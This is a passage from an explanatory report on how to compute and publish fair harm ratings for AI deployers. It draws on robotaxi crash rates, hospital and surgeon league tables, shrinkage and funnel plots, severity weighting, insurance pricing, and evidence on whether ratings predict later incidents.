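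Many of these were scrapes that a human driver would never report. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. Only 22% of the crashes met that test. Carrier Management (2026) gives the numbers by company: 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all others.

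The researchers could turn these counts into a rate only for Waymo, because it alone published usable mileage. They could use only 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, because its mileage figures cover only miles without a human driver. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. If the researchers had divided all 89 crashes by the driverless miles, Waymo's rate would have been 39% too high.

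Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

To make the comparison fair, Waymo compares crashes of the same severity and uses human data only for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same cities. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so two equally careful robotaxi companies, one in each city, could have very different crash rates.

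Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Waymo does not correct the other two benchmarks, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

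The two studies have very similar results for injuries, although they cover different years and handle unreported crashes differently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers. Results for single cities are less certain. For San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap exists because these figures count different crashes, and part may exist because IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

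The IIHS method will also be hard to repeat. Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable to read every description as the number of crashes grows, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential.

Miles are not the right unit for every harm on the road, either. Many of Waymo's driverless miles had no passenger, so dividing passenger injuries by all those miles makes the service look safer for passengers than it is. An empty car is as dangerous to pedestrians as a full one, so pedestrian injuries should be divided by all the miles. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) adds that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. The number of rides would be a better measure of exposure for those incidents.

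### What to ask of a deployer that wants a rating

Waymo's disclosures are a good model for other industries. The release notes from Waymo (2025) list files with the miles driven in each location and the federal report number of each crash, and they link to earlier versions of the data. An outsider can check the crashes against NHTSA's records and recalculate the rates. A database builder can't force a hospital or bank to publish anything, but can make a rating conditional on receiving the following every quarter:

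- the number of uses in the unit that the codebook specifies, broken down by system, task and affected group, with tests listed separately;
- the dates on which each system started, stopped or changed substantially;
- the exact counting rule, such as whether a summary that nobody opens counts as a use;
- recalculated figures for earlier periods whenever the counting rule changes;
- permission for an auditor to compare the totals with the system's logs.

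The audit matters because a deployer can halve its reported harm rate by doubling its exposure figure, which may be easier than hiding incidents. A hospital could raise the figure without misreporting anything by having its software write a new summary every hour. Counting only summaries that staff open would remove most of that advantage. The auditor can also compare the total with the hospital's admissions and its software supplier's bills.

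Deployers with poor records will be less willing to share their figures, so the rated group will probably be safer than the industry as a whole. The builder should list the organisations that declined, without scoring them, so that readers don't mistake the rated group for the whole industry.

### When no usable figure exists

A rough limit on how much each deployer uses AI is sometimes enough to compare them. At Waymo's driverless rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, Cruise's 50 crashes would correspond to about 39 million miles. If Cruise's cars could be shown to have driven much less than that in the study period, its crash rate must have been higher than Waymo's. This is only an illustration, because the Cruise figure may include supervised driving. Similarly, a hospital's number of admissions can set an upper limit on how many patients an AI tool affected.

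If the builder has to estimate exposure for two deployers, the uncertainty factor shows how far apart their rates must be. When both estimates have the same factor *u* and their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the ratio between them is:

> uncertainty factor of the ratio = u^√2

If each deployer's exposure estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5, one recorded incident rate has to be about 1.8 times the other before exposure errors become an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the estimates could be off by a factor of 2, the ratio has to be about 2.7. Chance and unequal recording raise these thresholds.

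When even a rough estimate is impossible, the builder should publish the incidents without a rate. The deployer's revenue and number of staff are poor substitutes, because a large bank may use AI for few decisions and a small lender for all of them. Facial recognition in US policing is a good example of a case where no rate should be published. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often it leads to wrongful arrests, but found no systematic count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. They instead estimated the share of jurisdictions that use the technology, which was 20% of a sample of 268 cities in 2020 and perhaps 27% in 2024. That measure treats a department that runs one search a year the same as one that runs thousands. They classed the trend as unclassifiable. A ranking of individual police departments would need each department's own search count.

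## Computing a rating and its uncertainty

An analyst can calculate a deployer's harm rate from an incident count and a usage figure, but a fair rating takes several more steps. The analyst corrects the count for coding errors and unrecorded incidents, divides it by usage, adjusts for case mix, pulls rates based on little data towards the average, weights the incidents by severity, and turns the result into a published band.

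### From corrected count to rate

Suppose a search finds 3 incidents at a deployer with 0.5 million uses, and tests show that the search finds only half of such incidents. The best estimate is then 12 per million uses. The analyst can get there by doubling the count to 6 or by halving the uses to 0.25 million. Halving the uses is better, because the analyst has still seen only 3 incidents, and entering 6 would make the rate look more certain than it is. The general formula, which also covers precision and recording probability, is:

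> effective uses = uses × recording probability × recall ÷ precision

These factors are uncertain, so the analyst should recalculate the whole rating with many plausible values of each, as Lambros and Wilson did for the OWASP categories.

### Comparing each deployer with what its case mix predicts

Hospital ratings usually deal with case mix by dividing the observed number of deaths by the number to expect if the same patients had received average care. For AI, the expected number comes from multiplying a deployer's uses for each task by the average incident rate for that task, then adding up the results. Suppose the average is 10 incidents per million uses for emergency triage and 1 per million for booking appointments:

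| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Triage uses | 0.8 million | 0.2 million |
| Booking uses | 0.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Observed incidents | 9 | 6 |
| Incidents per million uses | 9 | 3 |
| Expected incidents | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.10 | 1.58 |

A's raw rate is three times B's, but B's is further above the rate expected for its work. New York State has published similar figures for named heart surgeons, and *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) reprints some of them. One surgeon lost 2.11% of patients and another 1.57%, but the first had much sicker patients, with an expected death rate of 4.11% against 2.50%. Dividing each surgeon's actual rate by the expected rate, then multiplying by the state average of 2.99%, gives adjusted rates of 1.54% and 1.88%, which reverses their order.

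Adjusting for the wrong factors can ruin a rating. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) advised the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. They give the example of a special cardiac unit that helps patients survive heart attacks. If the expected death rate took the unit into account, the hospital would get no credit for having it.

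The adjustment should cover the task and the people affected, but leave out staff training, the choice of model, and safeguards such as human review. Suppose lenders average 5 wrongful refusals per million decisions when an employee checks the software's output, 20 when nobody does, and 8 overall. A lender dismisses its reviewers, and its rate rises from 5 to 20. If the analyst adjusts for human review, the lender's ratio of actual to expected wrongful refusals stays at 1, which hides the increase. Without that adjustment, the ratio rises from about 0.6 to 2.5.

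Even the task is partly the deployer's choice. A company that offers a general chatbot as a therapist has chosen dangerous work, and comparing it only with other therapy chatbots hides that choice. The unadjusted rate should therefore appear beside the ratio. Ash and colleagues give a related example of two hospitals with expected death rates of 6% and 16%. If both perform as expected, both have a ratio of 1.0, so a particular patient can't use the ratios to choose between them.

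Adjusting for the characteristics of the people affected can hide harm. Ash and colleagues explain that if minority patients generally have worse outcomes, including race in the model gives hospitals credit for treating them, while leaving it out may penalise those hospitals. But in lending, worse treatment of minority applicants may be the harm the rating is supposed to detect, and adjusting for race would then keep it from counting against the lender.

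Two deployers also can't always be ranked by their ratios. Suppose both hospitals in the table had the same rates, 5 per million for triage and 2 per million for booking. A's ratio would be 0.54 and B's 1.21, only because A does more of the task at which both are better than average. Ash and colleagues note that the Medicare agency warned against comparing hospitals with each other, although it published the ratings on a website called Hospital Compare. A database builder can avoid the problem by publishing a ratio for each task, or by comparing only deployers with a similar mix of tasks.

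Deployers may also try to make their work look riskier than it is. The share of New York's heart surgery patients recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, after the state had begun its programme. The increase raised surgeons' expected death rates. A hospital could relabel appointment booking as triage, so the auditor who checks the usage total should also check how the hospital divides it between tasks.

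### Pulling thin data towards the average

A deployer with no incidents in its first 100,000 uses has an observed rate of zero, but that doesn't mean it is perfectly safe. Shrinkage replaces the zero with an estimate between the deployer's own rate and the average rate of comparable deployers. A common way to calculate this estimate is with the *gamma-Poisson model*. The Poisson part describes how a deployer's incident count varies by chance given its true rate, and the gamma part describes how true rates vary between deployers.

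Suppose comparable deployers average 2 incidents per million uses, and the analyst gives that average the weight of 1 million uses. Every deployer then starts with 2 imaginary incidents in 1 million imaginary uses, and the analyst adds its real data:

> shrunken rate = (2 + incidents) ÷ (1 + millions of uses)

For a deployer with 3 incidents in 0.5 million uses, this gives 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3 per million. The table compares it with a smaller and a larger deployer, and takes the counts as complete and the case mix as equal:

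| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Uses | 0.1 million | 0.5 million | 20 million |
| Raw rate per million | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Shrunken rate per million | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.2–5.1 | 1.1–6.8 | 1.4–2.6 |
| Chance of having the highest true rate | 17% | 70% | 13% |

The small deployer, with no incidents, is slightly more likely to be the worst of the three than the large one, with 40. This is because the large deployer's 20 million uses are enough to show that its rate is close to average, while the small one's 100,000 are too few to show much about its rate. The medium deployer is probably the worst, but there is a 30% chance that it isn't.

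Giving the average a weight of 1 million uses implies that 95% of deployers' true rates lie between about 0.2 and 5.6 per million. If deployers were more alike, the average should get more weight. With a weight of 5 million uses, the medium deployer's estimate would fall to 2.4, and with 0.2 million it would rise to 4.9. The analyst should therefore estimate the weight from the spread of rates among many deployers, after allowing for chance, and publish the results under a few alternative weights.

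If the search had found only half of the medium deployer's incidents, the right correction would be to halve the uses, which gives 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4.0. Doubling the count instead would give 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.3, because it would include three unseen incidents as evidence.

The same method works after a case-mix adjustment, with expected incidents in place of uses. An average of 2 incidents per million uses, weighted as 1 million uses, equals 2 expected incidents, so the analyst adds 2 to both the observed and expected counts. The ratio of observed to expected incidents becomes 11 ÷ 10.2 = 1.08 for Hospital A and 8 ÷ 5.8 = 1.38 for Hospital B. Their 95% intervals are about 0.5–1.8 and 0.6–2.5, so the data don't establish which hospital does worse for its case mix.

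When Medicare used shrinkage, critics complained that it hid the performance of small hospitals by moving their estimates close to the national average. Ash and colleagues defend the method because the raw ratios of very small hospitals are a poor guide to their quality. But they urge the agency to consider different targets for different kinds of hospital, such as small rural ones and large urban ones. The target matters just as much for AI deployers. If small lenders are generally worse than large ones, pulling their estimates towards the overall average makes small lenders look better than they are. Pulling the estimates towards the average for small lenders is more accurate overall, but it gives a careful small newcomer a worse estimate because of its size.

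### League tables and funnel plots

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined how far school and surgeon rankings reflect real differences. They adjusted the exam results of 325 English schools and colleges for students' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75, about two-thirds of the pairs were still too close to tell apart. Goldstein and George Leckie later found that only a handful of schools were identifiably better or worse than average, Public Finance reported.

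The surgeons' ranks were just as unstable. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated intervals for the ranks of 17 New York surgeons by simulating plausible death rates thousands of times and ranking the surgeons each time. They could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half. With shrinkage, that number fell to two. Shrinkage makes each estimate more accurate, but it also moves the estimates closer together, so small errors change the order more easily. In one year, 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other. This much movement is normal when most surgeons perform about equally well, though critics blamed the risk adjustment.

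A *funnel plot* shows the same data without ranking deployers. Each deployer is a point, with its expected number of incidents on the horizontal axis and its observed-to-expected ratio on the vertical axis. Curved lines mark the range in which 95% of average deployers would fall by chance. The range is wide on the left, where deployers have few expected incidents, and narrows to the right. It runs from 0.25 to 2 for a deployer with 4 expected incidents, and from about 0.8 to 1.2 for one with 100.

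On such a plot, the medium deployer from the table, with 1 expected incident and a ratio of 3, lies within the limits, because an average deployer of that size would have three or more incidents about 8% of the time. In a league table, the same ratio looks alarming. About five in 100 average deployers should fall outside the 95% lines by chance, and wider lines at 99.8% help to avoid accusing them.

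The usual 95% limits are too narrow for very large deployers. With 1,000 expected incidents, chance alone would keep 95% of ratios between about 0.94 and 1.06, so a small difference in press coverage could push a company outside the limits. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, from the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, describes a funnel for hospitals that stops narrowing at high volumes because risk adjustment is never complete. If unmeasured differences in recording and case mix typically change the ratios by 20%, the limits at 1,000 expected incidents should be about 0.6 and 1.4. The guide *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* explains that the methods for estimating this extra variation come partly from research that combines clinical trials.

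### Why average severity is misleading

So far, a death counts as much as a lost parcel. The obvious remedy is to average the severity levels, but this assumes that every step on the scale is equally large. Suppose two deployers have the same use and ten incidents each:

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 incidents | 9 | 0 |
| Level 2 incidents | 0 | 10 |
| Level 5 incidents | 1 | 0 |
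| Average if the levels count 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average if they count 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | 10.9 | 3.0 |

Both sets of weights preserve the order of the levels, but they rank the deployers differently. A deployer can also lower its average per incident by causing more minor harm. If A caused another 90 level 1 incidents, its average in the first version would fall from 1.4 to 1.04. The rating should therefore use the total weighted harm per million uses.

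Sometimes the order of the severity levels is enough to show which of two deployers is worse. If one has a higher rate of incidents at or above every level, it is worse under any weights that rise with severity. The order doesn't settle the comparison between A and B, because B has more incidents at level 2 or above and A has more at level 5. In such cases, someone has to decide how many minor harms are as bad as one catastrophe.

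Two recent methods try to avoid that decision. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analysed 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC. It ranked nine affected groups by severity, with artists and content creators lowest, workers in the middle and the general public highest. For each type of harm, it plotted the cumulative share of annotations against the rank of the group affected, and used the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 1. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

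Vei and colleagues present the score as free of assumptions about the distance between ranks. But the area simplifies to:

> score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

The steps between ranks are still equal, since moving an annotation from rank 1 to rank 2 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 8 to rank 9. The ranks also reflect who was harmed, not how badly. Vei and colleagues offer this order of groups only as an illustration, but under it an incident that mildly misleads the general public scores higher than one that kills a worker. Their results barely changed when they randomly swapped up to five neighbouring pairs of groups, but across all possible orders the score for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

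*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies a different method to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something is distributed, such as income among households, and a Lorenz zonoid extends this to several quantities at once. Here, the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each severity level for direct, indirect and inferred harm. By this measure, environmental harm was the most concentrated and malicious content the least.

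That result is almost the opposite of a severity ranking. On one of the two main concentration measures, the ten types of harm rank in exactly the reverse of their order on the AI Harmonics score for direct harm. Environmental harm is highly concentrated because nearly all incidents have the lowest environmental rating, which includes cases with no such harm. The formulas also ignore the order of the levels, so a type of harm would get the same value whether every incident were catastrophic or negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that high values do not by themselves indicate greater severity, so a deployer rating shouldn't use them to measure it.

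Money is a more practical common scale. It lets an analyst add a privacy breach to a lost deposit, and insurers pay claims in money. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that public databases rarely include the exact cost of an incident. Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to harm to rich people, since they have more to lose, and settlements depend partly on the victim's lawyers. One large incident can also dominate the total. If a deployer has 12 incidents that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $5 million, the largest accounts for 98% of the cost, and the rating depends almost entirely on whether it happened during the period measured.

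Rating each type of harm separately avoids having to weigh one type against another, but each rating then rests on fewer incidents. A deployer with 12 incidents has a 95% interval for its expected number of about 6 to 21. If those 12 are split evenly among four types of harm, the interval for each type is about 0.6 to 9. A reasonable compromise is to publish one rate for all harm and another for serious harm, with a fixed threshold for "serious" within each harm type, and to add separate ratings only where there are enough incidents. Serious incidents are rarer, so their rate needs its own average to shrink toward and its own amount of shrinkage before anyone applies weights.

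### Adding audits and expert judgement

For a deployer with few incidents, an audit can be more informative than the industry average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails in realistic use, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail to find out how bad a failure could be. Both tests examine the current system, while incident records may describe a version the deployer has since replaced.

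In the gamma-Poisson model, an audit can change the starting average. Suppose tests of the small deployer's system predict 6 incidents per million uses, and the analyst gives this prediction the weight of 1 million uses. With no incidents in 0.1 million uses, the estimate becomes 6 ÷ 1.1, or 5.5 per million, instead of 1.8. The audit's influence fades as data accumulate. The deployer's own record gets 9% of the weight after 0.1 million uses, 33% after 0.5 million and 95% after 20 million. A fixed blend, such as OWASP's 75% for expert votes and 25% for incident data, gives the data the same weight however many incidents there are.

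Choosing how much weight to give the audit is difficult. It requires auditing many deployers and checking whether those with poor results later have more incidents. Until that is done, a modest weight is safer, and the rating should show the audit result separately so that readers can see how much it contributed.

Property insurers have long rated precautions. One US schedule, dating back to 1915, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire services, water supply and emergency communications, and insurers charge less where scores are better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and governance. It argues that such schedules work, citing an estimate that up-to-date building codes bring $11 in benefits for every dollar they cost. That estimate supports building codes, but it doesn't show that a community's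 score predicts its losses.

### How insurers price AI risk

Insurers have a different question from regulators, because they need to predict what a deployer will cost them. They should therefore include the human reviewers and other safeguards that a fair comparison of conduct leaves out of the case-mix adjustment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a schematic formula:

> premium = severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

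The accumulation loading covers the risk that one fault, such as a defect in a widely used model, leads to claims from many customers at once. In an invented example, a deployer with 3 million uses and 2 claims per million uses, at $50,000 per claim, has an expected loss of $300,000. A 25% discount for safeguards, a 20% surcharge for a risky sector, a 10% accumulation loading and a 10% profit margin bring the premium to $330,000.

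The factors can easily overlap. If the probability comes from tests of this system, it already reflects the safeguards, and a discount for safeguards would count them twice. Such discounts can be large. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports.

This pricing makes little use of public incident data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explains that systematic insurance claims for AI agents do not yet exist. Its model takes loss sizes from assumed scenarios and uses incident databases only to identify kinds of harm and reporting biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds an index from AIID records, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Incidents rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025 while use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The index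 covers the whole industry, so it can't rate individual companies. Some of its components, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned, also rise when a company polices its users more strictly.

Testudo, an insurance start-up, comes closer to pricing individual companies from such records. Reinsurance News reports that its platform collects data on AI lawsuits, regulation and incidents to help insurers identify and quantify risks. Atrium, an insurer at Lloyd's of London, backs Testudo's cover for claims over AI-generated content and cites Testudo's finding that lawsuits over generative AI rose 137% in a year. The announcements give no formula that would let an outsider check a premium. Lawsuit counts and the news-based controversy scores that investors buy can't show which company is riskier unless they are adjusted for how much each company's AI is used and how much press coverage the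 company gets.

### Turning the estimate into a band

A published band should depend on how likely a deployer is to be worse than average, not on its rank. Ash and colleagues recommend reporting such probabilities. A simple rule would label a deployer "worse than expected" if there is at least a 95% chance that its true rate is above the average for comparable deployers, and "better than expected" if there is at least a 95% chance that it is below. The rest would get "no clear difference" or "too little data".

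The three deployers with 0, 3 and 40 incidents have a 35%, 82% and 48% chance, respectively, of being above the average of 2 per million, so none would be labelled "worse" or "better". The small deployer with 0 incidents should be labelled "too little data", because its interval of 0.2–5.1 is barely narrower than the 0.2–5.6 it would have without any record.

This caution means that small, dangerous deployers often go unflagged, which leaves the people they affect at risk. A deployer that is twice as dangerous as average and has 0.5 million uses has only a 14% chance of falling above the 95% lines of a funnel plot. It would need about 6 million uses for an 80% chance. A looser rule would wrongly flag many careful deployers. Flagging every deployer with 0.5 million uses whose raw rate is at least twice the average would catch 59% of those that are twice as dangerous, but also 26% of those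 that are exactly average.

The right balance depends on what happens to a deployer that gets flagged. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes how UK regulators moved towards using data to target their inspections. Inspecting a safe deployer wastes some time but can show that the flag was a mistake, so a regulator needs less evidence to inspect a deployer than to label it publicly. The medium deployer has a 53% chance of a true rate at least 50% above average, which seems enough to justify an inspection. An insurer can instead charge every small deployer more to cover the uncertainty, but then the safe ones subsidise the dangerous ones until their records are long enough to tell them apart.

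## Testing, publishing and correcting the ratings

A hospital that sees "worse than expected" beside a supplier's name will assume that the supplier's AI is more likely than others to harm patients next year. The people who build the ratings can test that assumption before publishing them, by calculating ratings from earlier years' data and checking how well they predict later incidents.

### Predicting the next year's incidents

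Large deployers have more incidents than small ones, and some sectors are riskier than others. Anyone can predict that much without a rating, so the rating has to do better than a forecast from size and sector alone. The test could go like this:

1. Calculate each deployer's harm rate from the records available at the end of 2024, with the codebook and formula planned for publication, and save the results.
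2. Once the records for 2025 are reasonably complete, multiply each saved rate by the deployer's uses in 2025. This is the rating's forecast.
3. Multiply the same uses by the sector's average rate up to 2024. This is the simple forecast.
4. Compare both forecasts with the actual counts.

If incident counts vary by chance as the Poisson model assumes, the rating's advantage for each deployer is:

> gain = actual × ln(rating's forecast ÷ simple forecast) − (rating's forecast − simple forecast)

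Here is the result for three invented deployers:

| | Deployer A | Deployer B | Deployer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple forecast | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rating's forecast | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Actual incidents | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Gain | −0.08 | 0.36 | −0.07 |

The gains add up to 0.21, so the actual counts were about 1.2 (e^0.21) times as probable under the rating's forecast as under the simple one. The rating did better because it picked out B, but an advantage this small could easily be luck. A real test needs many more deployers. It also has to allow time for late reports, because many incidents reach the public databases more than a year after the harm began.

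Even a good result is weak evidence if the later incidents come from the same database. If journalists consistently expose a larger share of one deployer's incidents than of another's, a rating that reflects this difference in publicity will easily beat the simple forecast at predicting next year's records. The test can reveal that a rating is only noise, but it can't reveal that a rating measures publicity instead of safety. *Is Bigger Safer?*, which studied US data breaches from 2005 to 2017, found that larger and better-known organisations had a higher risk. This may be because attackers prefer famous targets, or because the breaches of famous organisations are more likely to become public.

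A stronger test checks the ratings against harm found independently. An auditor could check a random sample of each deployer's outputs, but if 4 uses in a million cause harm, finding 10 harms would take about 2.5 million checks. Errors that can lead to harm, such as summaries that omit an allergy, are more common, so the audit should count those, whether or not a doctor caught them.

Regulators' findings are another option. According to GAO's *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, industry experts consider disciplinary actions a better indicator of doctors' competence than malpractice payments. But official records also contain mistakes. *Inaccurate, outdated, and flawed*, a trade-press account of the audit, says about a third of the reports on restrictions of doctors' clinical work were inaccurate. For AI, the findings should come from inspections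 scheduled at random or in rotation. If the regulator inspects deployers because of bad press or a bad rating, it will find more problems at the ones it already suspected.

Insured losses can include incidents that no journalist heard about, but they leave out uninsured deployers and victims who never claim. Insurers also don't have many AI claims yet. Testing against several sources is best, since each covers different harms. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, predicted cyber incidents from the technology visible on organisations' websites. When they checked their model against different incident datasets, they found that ransomware victims differed in important ways from victims of breaches in general.

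### Do outside cybersecurity ratings predict breaches?

Security rating firms such as Bitsight have faced the same problem for years. They score companies on what outsiders can observe over the internet, such as out-of-date software, and buyers and insurers use the scores. Bitsight lists several studies in which its ratings correlate with security incidents. A correlation alone doesn't show that the ratings help predict incidents once a company's size and sector are known.

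Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, made that comparison for 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. They measured how often a model gave a company with a breach a higher risk score than a company without one. Guessing would achieve 50%. A model using sector and number of employees achieved 76.5%. Adding Bitsight's ratings raised this by only 1.3 percentage points, to 77.8%, and adding information about the companies' suppliers raised it to 78.8%. The ratings brought no clear improvement among the companies with the highest risk scores, which a regulator would probably inspect first.

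Even that small gain is uncertain evidence. Hu and colleagues trained their models on a random 70% of the companies and tested them on the rest, so they did not check whether a model fitted to one period works in a later one. Some of the breach data came from Bitsight. The simple forecast may also depend partly on reporting, because US health care organisations have to report breaches that companies in other sectors may be able to keep quiet.

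Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, used a more independent source, the breaches affecting more than 500 people that hospitals must report to the US health department. Each additional point on Bitsight's scale, which runs from 250 to 900, was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so a rise of 50 points implies about 26% lower odds. Because their model compares each hospital with itself in other years, the result suggests that a hospital becomes safer as its rating rises, but doesn't show whether the higher-rated of two hospitals is safer. Johnson had also advised Bitsight and held stock options in it.

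### Past malpractice claims as a predictor

Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analysed 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 US doctors over ten years. Just 1% of practising doctors accounted for 32% of the claims, according to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016). Chance would explain some of this concentration, because most doctors have no paid claims in ten years, so a small group would have a large share even if claims fell at random. If the same number of claims had been spread at random over about 880,000 doctors, the 1% with the most claims would still have had about 17% of them.

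Recurrence is better evidence that doctors really differ. The Hospitalist reports that doctors with two paid claims had almost twice the risk of another. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, used one five-year period to predict the next:

| Paid claims, 2009–2013 | Doctors | Share with a paid claim, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
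| 1 | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| 3 or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |

A doctor's past claims clearly predict later ones, but they are a poor way to identify which doctors will have one. Even among doctors with three or more earlier claims, 63% had none in the next five years. Of the doctors who had a claim in those five years, 83% had none in the earlier period. Similarly, a buyer who avoided every AI deployer with a past incident could fail to avoid most of the deployers that will have one later.

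Hyman and colleagues also simulated claims striking doctors at random at each state's average rate. In the simulation, 16 doctors had three or more claims in the second period, compared with 883 in reality. The simulation ignores specialty, so part of that gap exists only because some specialties, such as neurosurgery, are riskier than others, such as family medicine. Data from Illinois, which include specialties, suggest that specialty doesn't explain the whole gap. Compared with doctors who had no earlier claims, those with one had about 3.1 times the risk of a later claim in high-risk specialties and 4.2 times the risk in the others.

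None of this establishes that doctors with several claims give worse care. Hyman and colleagues call paid claims an "imperfect signal" of low-quality care, and their data cannot separate poor technique from poor communication, which also leads patients to sue. Some doctors may take on riskier patients. Boodman (2016) reports that Studdert accepted this but thought it could not explain the whole pattern, and that he considered substandard care the obvious candidate explanation. US law, as quoted in LSU Law's *National Practitioner Data Bank*, forbids users of the government's payment register to presume that a settlement means malpractice occurred. The data for both periods also come from that register, so a doctor whose employer always keeps doctors' names out of settlements will have a clean record in both.

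Doctors' recent claims predicted new ones better than old claims did. Of doctors whose only claims were in the previous five years, 12.2% had another, compared with 8.4% of those whose only claims were six to ten years old. AI systems change much faster than doctors do, so old incidents should probably count for less, and a builder can use the predictive test to estimate how much less. Hyman and colleagues also checked whether lawyers target doctors with known claims, which would make past claims a self-fulfilling prediction. They found no significant difference between the 19 states that publish doctors' paid claims and the rest. Journalists, unlike lawyers, might target companies with bad ratings. A builder could test this by withholding a random selection of ratings for the first year and comparing how many new records those companies and the others attract.

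### When surgeons avoid the sickest patients

Publishing a rating can change the behaviour it measures. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of these published rates they accepted only healthier patients for bypass surgery.

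Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this with records of older patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They also compared bypass patients with everyone admitted for a heart attack, because a surgeon can decline to operate but a hospital has little control over who has a heart attack.

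Relative to bypass patients in other states, those in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7–5.3% less ill, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

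Earlier studies, by Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, had reached the opposite conclusion, that New York's report cards dramatically improved care. When Dranove and colleagues likewise looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, they found that deaths fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons choosing patients who were more likely to survive. This explains both sets of results, and the results for heart attack patients make it more convincing than the alternative that care improved. But their study covers only the first few years, and in the longer run weak surgeons may improve or stop operating. Even in that period the report cards had a good effect, as teaching hospitals began to treat more of the sickest patients.

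AI deployers could respond in the same way. Suppose a hospital uses AI to triage 90,000 routine patients, of whom 9 are harmed, and 10,000 complicated ones, of whom 20 are harmed. Without AI, 30 of the complicated patients would be harmed. If the hospital stops using AI for the complicated patients, its AI harm rate falls from 29 to 10 per 100,000 uses, but the total number of patients harmed rises from 29 to 39.

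Adjusting for case mix reduces the reward for avoiding high-risk patients but doesn't remove it. Dranove and colleagues point out that doctors know more about their patients than the analyst does, and that an unlucky year can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a lucky one helps it. They suggest reporting outcomes for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. They found no robust evidence of similar avoidance in California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness, although those states' less detailed data may have had little influence on surgeons. For AI triage, the equivalent is to publish harm among all emergency patients, including those whom staff triaged without AI.

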